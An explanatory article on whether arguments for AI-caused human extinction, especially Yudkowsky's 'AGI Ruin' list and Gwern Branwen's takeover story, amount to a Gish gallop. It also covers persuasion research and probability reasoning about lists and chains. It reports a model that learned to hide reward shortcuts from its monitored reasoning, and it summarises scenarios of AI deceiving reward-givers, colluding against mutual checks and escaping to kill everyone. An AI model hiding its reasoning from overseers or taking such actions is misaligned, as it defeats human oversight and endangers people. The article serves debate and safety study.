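# Accusations of Gish galloping in the debate over AI and human extinction

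## What a Gish gallop is and how it differs from a long argument

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Advocates, the people who think this risk is serious enough to act on, usually focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. They fear that companies will build AGI before anyone has solved alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Sceptics reply that the risk is negligible, unfounded or manageable by ordinary means. Some sceptics also accuse advocates of burying opponents under long lists of weak arguments, a tactic known as the Gish gallop. These sceptics usually cite "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a 2022 post by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The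 phrase "Gish gallop" itself has few recorded uses in the AI dispute, mostly in forum comments. Some advocates, in turn, complain that sceptics win public debates with one-line dismissals that take many minutes to answer.

A Gish gallop is the tactic of presenting so many arguments, with so little regard for their quality, that an opponent cannot answer them in the time available. The anthropologist Eugenie Scott, of the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), an American organisation that defends the teaching of evolution, coined the term in 1994. She named it after Duane Gish, a biochemist and the best-known debater of the Institute for Creation Research. After a run of calls about public debates between creationists and biologists, Scott wrote *Debates and the Globetrotters* (1994), which advised the biologists not to take part. The title likens the visiting scientist to the team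 that the Harlem Globetrotters used to beat for show.

Scott objected largely to the format. The creationist spoke for 45 minutes or an hour while the biologist sat silent, and the biologist then had to answer everything. Even a biologist who answered several points well lost because of what Scott called the "Yeah, but..." syndrome, in which a listener thinks the creationist may have been wrong about radiometric dating but wonders why nobody answered the point about polonium halos. Scott was willing to debate Gish on the radio, where she could interrupt and ask what a claim implied.

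Four conditions turn the definition into something one can check against a transcript:

1. The speaker presents many separate arguments.
2. The speaker shows little regard for their quality.
3. The opponent has too little time or space to answer them.
4. The speaker neither drops nor repairs the points that the opponent has refuted.

The condition about refuted points goes slightly beyond Scott's essay. It is meant to distinguish a galloper from someone who is often wrong but admits errors when shown them.

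"Little regard for quality" allows for some of the items to be true. In a 2023 remark to the Los Angeles Times that NCSE reprinted, Scott described the galloper's output as "a ton of information, accurate or not". The etymology site Wordorigins, in its entry *Gish gallop*, uses a different name, squid ink, for a torrent of accurate and relevant facts. The two usages are compatible if the condition concerns how the speaker chose the items, since someone who uses whatever is at hand will sometimes include something true.

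Writers disagree about whether intent to deceive should be a fifth condition. Boing Boing's *How to beat Trump's infamous debating tactic gish galloping* (2023) passes on the advice to tell the audience that the flood of claims is a deliberate attempt to distract. The blog post *Gish gallops gladly glibly gestated* (2012) attacks Gish's strategy but explicitly declines to call him dishonest. The philosopher Robert Talisse, quoted by Raw Story, says the tactic is meant "to paralyze and immobilize" the opponent, which a speaker can try to do while believing every word. The same disagreement appears in forum arguments about AI. The four conditions leave out intent because motive is hard to judge from a transcript, and an opponent with four minutes left has the same difficulty replying whether or not the speaker is sincere.

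### Refutation cost

The tactic depends on claims taking longer to answer than to make. Suppose a speaker makes ten claims of 10 seconds each, and each claim takes 60 seconds to answer. The speech lasts 100 seconds, but a full answer would take 600. An opponent with four minutes to reply can answer four of the claims if they use none of that time for their own case, which leaves six unanswered.

Even with equal time, an opponent can answer only one claim in six, however many there are, if each claim takes ten seconds to make and a minute to answer. At this admittedly extreme pace, a 45-minute speech would contain 270 claims, and a 45-minute reply would leave 225 of them unanswered.

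Scott gives an example of why an answer can take six times as long. A creationist says in one sentence that Stephen Jay Gould, a famous evolutionist, has said that the fossil record does not support gradual evolution. The biologist must explain that Gould was writing about the rate of evolution and never doubted that it happened, and that a scientist's fame does not make a claim true. If the audience knows little biology, the biologist must also give some background first. The popular version of the general point comes from the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini, who said in 2013 that refuting nonsense takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. People call this Brandolini's law, though it is a quip and the figure does not come from measurements.

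An argument that takes a great deal of work to refute is not necessarily a Gish gallop. If a speaker makes ten claims and an opponent can answer only four, six go unanswered even if all ten are sound. A single glib sentence can also take a great deal of work to refute, even when it stands alone.

### Practices that resemble it

Spreading, a blend of "speed" and "reading", is the practice in American competitive debate of talking extremely fast to fit in more arguments than the other team can answer. It works because judges can penalise a team for every argument it fails to answer. Senator Ted Cruz, a champion debater as a student, has called it "a pernicious disease", while its defenders say that speed allows more depth. Like a Gish gallop, spreading presents many arguments and leaves too little time to answer them all. But the arguments need not be bad, and both teams know the convention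 and can train for it. A trained judge also keeps track of which arguments were answered, whereas a Gish galloper relies on an audience that has only a general impression to go on.

Switching is moving to a new argument once the last one is refuted, without admitting the refutation. Yudkowsky's *Logical Rudeness* (2010) describes it with an example from a real conversation about AI safety. The other person claimed to be building AGI within five years and saw no need to work on "Friendly AI", an older name for roughly what people now call alignment. He first argued that all AIs are automatically ethical. When Yudkowsky made headway against that, he argued that Friendly AI was clearly too hard, since Yudkowsky's own institute had not solved it. When Yudkowsky made headway against that too, he returned to his first argument. Switching shares the gallop's refusal to concede, but it doesn't require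 many arguments or a time limit. Having a second reason in reserve is reasonable if one first admits that the earlier reason has failed. Yudkowsky asks for this admission, and also asks people to lead with the reason that actually moves them, so that the other side does not waste effort on one that doesn't. He set this standard twelve years before the list that drew the accusation of galloping.

A long argument with a source for each step may have as many parts as a Gish gallop. The sources make it easier to refute, because a critic can look up the passage instead of guessing where the claim came from, and can take a month over a written text. Some authors cite works that do not support them, but a critic can show the mismatch in a few lines. How much one bad step weakens the argument depends on whether the parts are separate reasons, each enough by itself, or a chain of steps that all have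 to hold.

A scientific paper with 100 references looks overwhelming, but it seldom contains 100 arguments, because most of the references support a handful of claims. Referees and readers do not have to respond within four minutes, as a debater might, and journals publish corrections, if slowly. Padding the bibliography with unread papers would show little regard for quality, but it still would not make the paper a Gish gallop.

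A lawyer's list of defences is harder to distinguish from a Gish gallop. The lawyer might argue that the client was not there, that if he was there he did not strike anyone, and that if he did it was self-defence. The defences are separate, some are weak, and the lawyer may not believe them all. The list differs from a gallop because of court procedure. The other side gets notice and time to respond, and a defence that the judge has thrown out can't be used again during the trial. Without those rules, in a television debate for example, the same list would be much closer to a gallop.

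The creationist's opening speech is nearly a clear case of a Gish gallop. It covers transitional forms, radiometric dating and the second law of thermodynamics, mixes half-truths with plain errors, and leaves the opponent no chance of replying in full. But a listener can only suspect a gallop at this stage, because nobody has refuted anything yet. Confirming it requires seeing what the speaker does with refuted points, either in the rebuttal or at a later debate, where the speaker might repeat the same claim about polonium halos unchanged.

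### Whether quantity persuades

In 1984 the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo published the classic experiment on the number and quality of arguments. Undergraduates read an editorial in favour of introducing compulsory comprehensive examinations at their university. As Catapano explains in *15 reasons you should read this article!*, the editorial gave either three or nine arguments, which were either strong or weak. To vary how much the students had at stake, some read that the examinations would begin the next year and others that they were ten years off. One strong argument was that the national accrediting board would give the university its highest rating, and one weak argument was that examining graduates but not undergraduates was like racial discrimination.

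Among students with little at stake, nine arguments persuaded better than three, whether they were strong or weak. Students with much at stake were more convinced by nine strong arguments than by three, but less convinced by nine weak ones than by three. The relevant comparison for the gallop is between many bad arguments and a few good ones. Weaver, Hock and Garcia (2014), in *"Top 10" reasons*, report that in the same experiment nine specious arguments persuaded the students with little at stake more than three strong ones did, but persuaded those with much at stake less. The usual explanation is that people who are not weighing each argument count them instead, a rule of thumb that Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, phrase as "length implies strength".

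This result deserves some suspicion. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, had found nearly the reverse for uninvolved readers. Six arguments persuaded them no more than two did, and their opinions depended on whether they liked the speaker. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, a 1987 experiment, compared nine arguments of moderate quality with three and found no significant main effect. Radboud University's project *The quality and quantity of arguments* began in June 2026 to repeat the classic study four times, on the grounds that hardly anyone has replicated it. Its results are due by 2029.

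Later work suggests that padding an argument can make it less persuasive. Weaver and colleagues showed 34 smokers either an official list of ten reasons to quit or just the two strongest. On a seven-point scale, the inclination to quit averaged 5.36 after two reasons and 3.90 after ten. The sample is tiny, but a similar test that gave 107 students reasons to vote had a result in the same direction. In Catapano's experiments with product and restaurant recommendations, a person who gave many arguments seemed more expert but also more biased, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

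The largest studies, which used conversations with AI chatbots, suggest that making more claims is more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had models argue political issues with 76,977 people. Across persuasion strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim was correlated with about 0.3 percentage points more attitude change, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) came nearer to a causal test in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their AI wrote 294 words per reply, against 54 for elite human debaters, and beat those debaters by 4.1 points even after they had been coached. The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to human length and speed. Coaching led the debaters to make 54% more claims,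 with no significant gain in persuasion. But that was only about 1.6 extra claims per conversation, which at 0.3 points each would add about half a point, too little for the experiment to detect.

None of these experiments made an opponent answer under a time limit, so they are evidence about how an audience reacts to the number of arguments, but not about what happens when there isn't time to answer them all. Together, they suggest that a gallop works best on listeners who have little at stake and aren't checking the claims, and that it is unlikely to work on readers who go through the items one by one.

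### Answering a gallop

The journalist Mehdi Hasan offers a three-step response in his book *Win Every Argument* (2023), which Boing Boing summarises. He advises the opponent to demolish the weak claims, tell the audience what the galloper is doing, and then refuse to budge, so that the galloper has to argue on ground the opponent has chosen. This makes sense because an opponent who can answer only four claims in ten should at least choose which four, and refusing to budge makes it harder for the galloper to switch to another claim. But demolishing the silliest claim shows that the speaker was careless and may leave the best one unanswered. It also takes only two seconds to say "That's a Gish gallop", while someone who has in fact made ten careful points will need several minutes to show that the label does not fit.

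Scott preferred to change the rules. She proposed debates on one narrow topic at a time, with ten minutes for the opening, five for the rebuttal and two for a last word, after which the sides would switch roles. Shorter time limits alone would not help much, because a speaker can still make sixty 10-second claims in ten minutes, and an opponent who needs a minute to answer each one can answer only five in the rebuttal. Most of the benefit comes from the narrow topic, because claims about a single subject tend to share errors, so one explanation can refute several of them. Scott said the Institute for Creation Research refused to debate whenever anyone offered it these terms.

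## The accusation against those who warn of extinction

The clearest recorded case of someone calling an argument for AI extinction a Gish gallop is a one-line comment from 2022 on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded and a centre of the debate over existential risk. The comment was posted under Gwern Branwen's story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022). In the story, an AI system at an imaginary company reads about Clippy, a name that refers both to Microsoft's old paperclip assistant and to a thought experiment about an AI that turns the world into paperclips. The system suspects that it may be Clippy, spreads across the internet through software flaws and kills everyone. Branwen, who writes about machine learning, wanted to imagine a sudden takeover using only known kinds of neural network, and filled the text with links to papers and other sources.

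One reader felt "overwhelmed by the number of hyperlinks" and was impressed that every one led to a clear example of how such a takeover could work. A user named Jiro called the links a Gish gallop.

### The replies to Jiro

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, asked whether any of the linked articles failed to support the story. He thought it better to give references for the arguments implicit in a story than to leave them out. Another commenter objected that the links support the steps of a single argument, whereas a galloper's arguments are independent. The commenter added that forbidding complicated arguments with many steps would harm discussion even more than people who keep changing their arguments do. The commenter is right about the form of the story, but whether the links support the steps remains an open question.

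Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, took the charge as an accusation of deceit. He pictured a galloper as a creationist who exploits a timed debate to trick people, and he thought it absurd to see Branwen that way, since writers have plenty of honest reasons to put details and sources in a story. Habryka considered a milder possibility, that Branwen had slipped into a habit of giving readers more than they could follow. He put Jiro's hypothesis at about 1%, but he had also called it "plausible", and much of the thread debated what that word means. If a gallop doesn't require intent, Branwen's honesty is no defence, but Jiro would still have to show that Branwen chose the links carelessly.

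Bensinger wrote out the comment he wished Jiro had left. Its imaginary author calls the story a gallop only after clicking on the first three references, reporting a specific problem with each, and inferring that the rest of the scenario will probably fail in the same way. Bensinger would also have accepted a comment from someone who had clicked on three references, understood none of them, and asked for a simpler version or a place to learn the background. The second comment is more realistic for most people, who can't check even one machine-learning paper.

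Jiro replied that refuting one reference in a Gish gallop is pointless because so many others would remain. When someone objected that scientific papers cite far more references, Jiro said that if the impressed reader counted every link as evidence, a critic would have to answer them all. But a critic who accepts this reasoning never has to identify a bad link, and without one nobody can tell a careless collection of links from a careful one.

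Two other readers did check one of the links. A user called LGS wrote that many of the story's links do not support the claims attached to them, called this "the gish-gallop thing", and gave as an example Branwen's phrase "learning implicit tree search à la MuZero". MuZero is a DeepMind program that plays Go and other games. LGS objected that MuZero's designers built the search through possible moves into the program, so the paper does not show a network learning to search by itself. Another user, nostalgebraist, disagreed, because the network learns during training to predict what the built-in search will recommend and so may pick up some form of search of its own. LGS wanted evidence that it does, such as a network that beats humans at Go with the built-in search switched off, and the exchange stopped there. LGS had shown that one link was arguable, but not that many were. Still, it had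 taken three comments from people who knew the subject to get that far on a seven-word phrase, which supports Jiro's point about the effort of checking.

The other reader, an anonymous cryptography researcher, checked the story's details and complained that Branwen showed ignorance in every field the researcher knew. At one point in the story, the AI exploits the way a zero-knowledge proof handles floating-point numbers, which computers store to limited precision. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The researcher said that nobody builds these proofs with floating-point numbers, because a proof that normally takes about a second could then take minutes or hours. Branwen replied that the detail was deliberate, since cryptocurrency projects make absurd design mistakes all the time. Neither had conceded when a quarrel over the researcher's anonymity ended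 the discussion. The researcher never used the phrase "Gish gallop", but this was close to the criticism Bensinger had asked for.

Branwen had anticipated the charge. In the comments on *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, he considered presenting the story twice, first without links, so that readers would dismiss it as "technobabble gish galloping", and then with them, so that readers would find real papers behind details they had assumed were made up. Jiro thought the links made the story a gallop, but Branwen expected them to show that it wasn't one. Either way, a lot depends on whether readers click the links, and Branwen suspected that he was greatly overestimating how many would.

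### Yudkowsky's list

Branwen's story is fiction, so critics don't have to refute all of it. *AGI Ruin*, which Yudkowsky posted in June 2022, is a direct argument and a much larger target for the accusation. It has 43 numbered items in three sections. In the nine items of Section A, Yudkowsky argues that the problem is deadly and that nobody can put it off. He claims, for example, that AGI will not stop at human ability, and that people must get alignment right on the first critical try because a failure at a dangerous level of intelligence leaves nobody to try again. The 27 items of Section B cover technical obstacles, such as the difficulty of making good behaviour in safe training carry over to dangerous situations. The seven in Section C are about people, and in them he complains that the field of AI safety is making no real progress and that nobody has a plan.

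The total of 43 overstates the number of separate arguments for extinction, because the items in Section C are reasons to doubt that anyone will solve the problem, and some items in Section B overlap. Items 17 and 19, for instance, each open with "More generally" and broaden the preceding item.

Yudkowsky apologises for the form at the outset. He had tried several times to write a well-organised list and failed, because people have different ideas about why humanity would survive AGI, and some are loudly upset if he doesn't start with the point they find most important. He published "a poorly organized list of individual rants" rather than publish nothing. He presents the items as corrections to false beliefs held by different people, which helps explain why they read more like one side of many conversations than a single argument.

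Yudkowsky uses "rants" to apologise for the order of the items, though a critic could take the word to mean that he cared little about their quality. He writes in the same preamble that he thinks the items are true. He also admits to errors in advance, which people who Gish gallop don't usually do. In item 41 he writes that some of his analysis is certainly mistaken, though not necessarily in a hopeful direction, and he treats finding and fixing the flaws as a test of a capable researcher.

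The list is also hard for newcomers because Yudkowsky assumes that readers already accept orthogonality, the thesis that a system of any intelligence can have almost any goal, and instrumental convergence, the thesis that most goals give an AI reason to seek power and avoid being shut down. He tells everyone else that they need a different introduction. Readers who doubt either thesis will find little argument for it in the list.

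In 2023 Yudkowsky called in TIME magazine for a halt to AI development, and so many newcomers came to LessWrong to object that a moderator drafted a standard reply. The moderator wrote that people were calling the community "doomsday cultists and/or gish gallopers", and thought this a fairly reasonable first reaction to an extreme-sounding claim. This evidence is second-hand, and the moderator neither counted nor quoted the newcomers, but it suggests that Jiro was not the only person to make the accusation. Outside forums, the writer Cory Doctorow applied the phrase to claims about AI in a June 2026 essay.

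The moderator gave two reasons why the impression is understandable. First, many arguments for catastrophe are lists of reasons, so refuting one reason doesn't change everyone's mind. Even so, the moderator would have been "fairly excited" to see someone disprove individual claims in *AGI Ruin*, since each one disproved would make the problem easier. Second, LessWrong expects participants to have absorbed the ideas in the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on how to reason, and the moderator admitted that this looks "pretty gishgallopy" to someone who came to debate one point. This isn't strictly a Gish gallop, because the essays are mostly background rather than arguments for extinction, but it does make replying more work, all of which falls to the newcomer.

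### Answering the list in writing

Critics of *AGI Ruin* could take as long as they liked to reply. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who shares much of Yudkowsky's concern, published his own list, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, on 19 June 2022. Among other things, he objected that Yudkowsky's stories involve an AI far cleverer than it would need to be to do the damage. He also argued that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers a chance to learn. A list is the natural way to answer a list, and if making many numbered points were enough to count as a Gish gallop, Christiano's reply would count as one too.

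That August, members of DeepMind's alignment team gave their opinions of the arguments, and people were still going through the items in April 2026. One critic that month agreed to withdraw part of a critique after a reader objected that it misread item 19, a concession that seems unlikely in a live debate.

A mathematics graduate student had also written down disagreements with Yudkowsky when the list came out, and later found that about ten of them matched points in Christiano's reply. Because the two had worked separately, the overlap suggests that careful readers can find the list's weak points. But the student had kept the disagreements private, because turning them into a proper post seemed like more effort than it was worth and a newcomer to the field risked looking foolish.

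Yudkowsky asked why anyone would do this privately and urged people with objections to speak. Others replied that his scorn for other people's ideas was keeping objectors quiet. The student therefore stayed silent partly because refuting the list would take so much work, even without a time limit, and partly because of standing, which would have mattered about as much if the list had had five items.

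### Two items checked against later evidence

Whether Yudkowsky showed little regard for quality depends on how good the items are. Items 27 and 32 are convenient to check because later developments bear on them, but they are not a random sample of the 43.

In item 27 Yudkowsky argues that training an AI against a detector of "unaligned thoughts" partly produces better thoughts and partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Training favours whatever lowers the detector's reading, and a model can lower it either by no longer planning something bad or by planning it in a form that the detector misses. Yudkowsky cites no experiment.

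*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts mistakenly also covered the model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who looked only at the written reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

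Google's finding matches item 27 closely but not exactly. Yudkowsky was worried about an AGI that might be planning to kill people, while Google measured shortcuts taken by a present-day model. The two figures support the pessimistic half of item 27 well, but on their own they don't establish whether the model took fewer shortcuts overall, which would be the hopeful half.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the safety group Redwood Research, describes a similar accident at Anthropic, another leading AI company. Anthropic mistakenly trained against the chain of thought (CoT), or written reasoning, of its model Claude Mythos Preview in around 8% of training episodes. This was at least its second such incident. Redwood Research warns that the same kind of failure in more powerful systems would be dangerous. The warning is a sign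 that safety researchers now take the concern in item 27 seriously, but it is not further evidence that such training causes concealment.

Item 32 has held up less well. Yudkowsky argues there that words capture only the surface of human thought and that the rest can't go into any dataset, which makes it "hard and probably impossible" to train a powerful system entirely by imitating human words. Language models, which start by learning to predict human text, now write software, prove new theorems and help with research on their own successors. Someone who read item 32 quickly in 2022 would hardly have expected these abilities.

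The item is harder to refute when read closely. Yudkowsky was writing about systems trained "entirely" on imitation, and AI companies also train the leading models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks such as programming problems and the training strengthens whatever succeeds. Yudkowsky's defenders made this point in 2026. One of them read the item as a warning about a line of research, more discussed when the item was written, that aimed to build AI by imitating people. Yudkowsky also made an exception for a system powerful enough to contain "inner intelligences figuring out the humans", which he would no longer really count as imitation.

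With that exception, it is hard to see what result could have proved him wrong. He could count a weak pure imitator as confirmation and explain a powerful one by saying that it must contain inner intelligences. Someone using whatever argument was at hand would probably not have added such qualifications, but they protect the claim by giving readers little idea what to expect. Christiano and the graduate student had both objected to the argument about imitation in 2022, so careful readers could see its weakness without waiting for better models.

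### The complaint that there is no standard argument

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (November 2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make the related complaint that the case for extinction has no standard version for critics to answer. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, so they have a stake in the dispute.

This complaint is about a whole community, but a Gish gallop is something a single speaker does. If ten advocates each have a different reason for alarm, a critic who refutes one reason will then hear from nine advocates who never relied on it. The critic may feel that they are switching arguments, even though none of the nine is dodging anything.

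Advocates had tried to supply a standard argument before the essay appeared. In April 2023 Bensinger said he had been citing *AGI Ruin* to justify his worries, but that it was rather long and emphasised technical problems over the basics. He instead listed ten basic reasons, beginning with the claim that general intelligence is very powerful and that an AI able to do science would soon far outperform people. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published a book arguing the case, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett and his co-authors treated the book as the closest thing to a standard text and directed their criticism at it.

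Yudkowsky's preamble suggests that no single text has settled the matter because readers disagree about which objection is the important one. But advocates who commit to one line of argument face the opposite criticism. One forum commenter preferred a definite sequence of steps to a list of claims, but was still unmoved because the sequence assumed one path to AGI, which the commenter thought unlikely to be the real one. The commenter wanted an average over all possible paths, and knew of no better way to get it than an expert survey or a prediction market. An advocate who answered that objection with arguments would have to describe several paths, and would soon have a long list again.

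## How much it settles to refute one item on a list

Refuting one item may barely weaken a case built on separate reasons, but it defeats an argument whose steps must all hold. The percentages in the next few paragraphs are illustrations, and nobody has offered them as estimates of the risk from AI.

Suppose an advocate gives ten reasons to expect a disaster, each with a 10% chance of being right, and any one of them would be enough. The reasons are independent, so refuting one doesn't change the chances of the others. The chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. If a critic completely refutes one reason, that chance falls by only about four points, to 1 − 0.9^9, or 61%.

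Most of that 65% comes from assuming that the ten reasons are independent. If they are one idea in ten different wordings, they are either all right or all wrong, so the figure drops to 10% and refuting one reason refutes the rest.

Suppose the advocate's argument is a chain of ten steps, each 90% likely if the earlier ones hold. The chance that all ten hold is 35%, so the conclusion is probably false even though each step is likely. A critic who refutes any one step reduces that 35% to zero.

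Real arguments are often mixed. One step in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Bensinger's shorter list for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is that an AI able to do science would quickly outperform people. Bensinger supports this step with several advantages AI would have, such as speed and mathematical ability, and says that many of them would suffice individually. A critic who showed that AI will have no advantage in speed would therefore not refute the step.

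An argument might combine two necessary steps, each 80% likely, with a third that is 65% likely because it rests on the ten independent reasons above. The probability of its conclusion is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.65, or 42%. Refuting one of the ten reasons lowers this to 39%. Cutting one of the 80% steps to 10% lowers it to 5%, even though the critic has not fully refuted that step. A critic with time for one reply should therefore challenge a necessary step, and an advocate who wants a useful reply should say which steps are necessary.

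### Six items from *AGI Ruin*

Yudkowsky does not sort the 43 items of *AGI Ruin* in this way, so any sorting is partly a matter of judgement.

Items 3 and 4 come closest to being necessary steps. Item 3 is the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, and Yudkowsky writes that "practically all of the real lethality" comes from it. If people could survive a failure and try again, most of his technical obstacles would be ordinary engineering problems. In item 4 he argues that the world can't simply decide not to build AGI, because the chips are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving. If governments could stop everyone indefinitely, AGI might be as dangerous as he thinks without killing anyone. But he adds that humanity would still be threatened if it had unlimited retries but limited time, or unlimited time but only one try. By his account, refuting either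 item would greatly reduce the danger but not eliminate it.

Items 16 and 18 are separate reasons to expect alignment to fail. In item 16 Yudkowsky argues that training a system hard on some goal doesn't make it pursue that goal in new circumstances. His example is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who mostly care about other things. In item 18 he argues that an AI can earn a high reward either by doing what people want or by deceiving or replacing the people who hand out the reward. He says this would be lethal even if the AI had learned to pursue the reward exactly as intended, so someone who refuted item 16 would still have to answer item 18.

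Items 26 and 35 are objections to particular solutions. In item 26, Yudkowsky argues that even if reading an AI's internal workings revealed that a medium-strength system was planning to kill everyone, that wouldn't show anyone how to build a stronger system that wasn't. In item 35, he argues that having AIs check each other will stop working once they can make deals by reasoning about each other's code. Refuting item 35 would make that scheme worth considering again. If it worked, it could save everyone, but it might also fail for a reason Yudkowsky never listed.

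Someone can accept most of the items and still reject the conclusion. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* gives the ratings of eight researchers, who largely agreed with items 16 and 18 and split over items 4 and 35. They often accepted an item as stated but disagreed about how much it added to the risk, and afterwards wished they had scored the two separately. On item 26, for instance, one researcher mostly agreed but thought that proof of a murderous prototype would "massively" change humanity's position. In *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026*, a LessWrong user called lc agrees with most of the list but still has a "distinctly negative impression" of Yudkowsky's view. Their objection is that the argument relies on phrases such as "sufficiently powerful" without saying how powerful, which a count of refuted items would miss.

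### Whether extinction is a list or a chain

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares (2022) replied to several people who had told him that he seemed to think catastrophe required an unlikely series of events. He argued that survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right, and put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%. He grouped the requirements under three headings. The state of the world must be such that some leading organisation has a workable plan and enough time to carry it out. Researchers must see every lethal technical problem early enough to solve it. The organisation that gets AGI first must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones and must not leak the technology.

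Survival then requires every step to go right, so the case for ruin is a list of possible failures, any one of which would be enough. For example, if each of the three steps had an independent 50% chance of going right, all three would go right only 12.5% of the time, and the chance of ruin would be 87.5%.

That calculation works only if every requirement is necessary and none is missing. Soares concedes that some requirements trade off, because a good enough technical solution might make up for a badly run organisation. One commenter objected that Soares had also assumed, without listing it as a premise, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. If the AI had only an even chance of winning, the 87.5% would fall to about 44%. Bensinger defended the premise by arguing that human intelligence is a low bar. He noted that most people can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads,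 and that the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed 2,500 years of human thinking about Go after about 72 hours of practice against itself. The premise is still a necessary step, so a critic would gain far more by attacking it than by disputing one of the ways a company might mismanage AGI.

The three requirements are also correlated, as Soares admits. A civilisation competent enough to solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. He says that listing further problems can't push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about human competence. He also names the one development that would defeat his whole argument, which is humanity rapidly becoming much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else. Someone relying on a Gish gallop would be unlikely to volunteer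 that, and it also means that the length of his list matters much less than it appears to.

Yudkowsky had criticised this kind of multiplication six years earlier, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (March 2016). He discussed an article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles Donald Trump had to clear to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had cleared four of them. Silver's method then implied a 25% chance, but prediction markets put it at 74%, and Trump won the nomination.

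Yudkowsky blames three mistakes for such results. People forget that each stage's probability should assume success at all the earlier stages, even though a candidate who has won four times is probably stronger than anyone thought. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so a sceptic can make anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

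Some of Yudkowsky's readers objected to the word "fallacy". One recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, multiplied the probabilities of stages all the time. Another noted that the name lets people dismiss a calculation for having many stages without finding a mistake in it. Yudkowsky's "absolutely ridiculous" example was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of the dead for later revival, would work. Kaufman responded in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), and several readers thought Yudkowsky had never shown where Kaufman went wrong.

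The same mistakes can make an outcome look too likely. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that slightly overestimating the probability of each of many alternatives makes almost anything seem probable. If ten independent routes to disaster each have a 2% chance and an advocate puts each at 10%, the combined chance of disaster appears to be 65% instead of 18%. People seldom write out this calculation, and may just call the case "disjunctive" and leave the overestimate implicit.

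A sceptical forecaster who puts the chance of doom at around 10% also objected to how people around him treated careful attempts to split the risk into steps. These attempts tend to give low figures, which people took as proof that the method is biased. He thought they should also consider that the risk might be a chain, with a catastrophe caused by AI as one step, for example, and human extinction given that catastrophe as another. An ally of Soares replied that Soares had given good arguments but had not "debunked" the chain view. The ally added that whether a risk is a list or a chain depends on the facts of the case. The two disagree less than their estimates suggest, because both reject the idea that the form of an argument settles the matter.

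Some recent work avoids choosing between the two. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) divides the total into existential outcomes that follow a specified catastrophe and those that happen without one, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human control, and each route can have its own steps. This partly answers the forecaster, because the catastrophe is necessary on only one route. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort possible extinctions into five pathways. States, institutions, individuals or AI itself might intend to kill everyone, or extinction might happen without any such intent. Critch and Tsimerman rightly call it a tautology that survival requires preventing all five, but it would be equally true if all five were wildly improbable.

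### The sceptic's version

The political writer Richard Hanania reverses Soares's argument in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, saying that the case for doom fails if sceptics are right about just one of their objections. Ten objections, each with a 20% chance of being right, would give an 89% chance that the advocates are wrong. He then lists eight objections of his own, with probabilities he says he "just made up". They include diminishing returns to intelligence (25%), alignment being fairly trivial (30%) and AI research stagnating indefinitely (35%). Together the eight give an 88% chance that the advocates are wrong, which leaves a 12% chance that they are right. He reduces this to 4% by allowing for the chance that the danger is real but nobody can do anything about it.

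Hanania admits that some of his objections overlap. One is arguably a special case of another, and two more are "conceptually pretty close". Counting each pair as one objection, with the higher of its two probabilities, raises the advocates' chance of being right from 12% to about 22%. If all eight objections overlapped completely, the same probabilities would give the advocates a 65% chance. He replies that one could also split the objections further and get a lower figure, but splitting an objection shouldn't lower the figure unless the objection's original probability was too low.

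Refuting one item on his list also changes the result little. AI research has not stagnated, but if a critic removed the 35% objection about stagnation entirely, the advocates' chance would rise only from 12% to 19%. A commenter on the post remarked that one could prove doom in the same way, by listing many ways in which AI could kill everyone.

Advocates use this format too. Liron Shapira, who hosts debates about AI risk, has a "Doom Train" of 11 claims, and a sceptic must accept at least one of them. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, a 2026 essay, assigns a probability to each claim and arrives at a 42% chance of doom, before the author averages in the much lower estimates of expert forecasters. A 42% chance corresponds to giving each of the 11 claims about an 8% chance of being true, whereas Hanania's figures average about 23%. Nearly all of the disagreement is about these probabilities,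 and neither author has much evidence for them.

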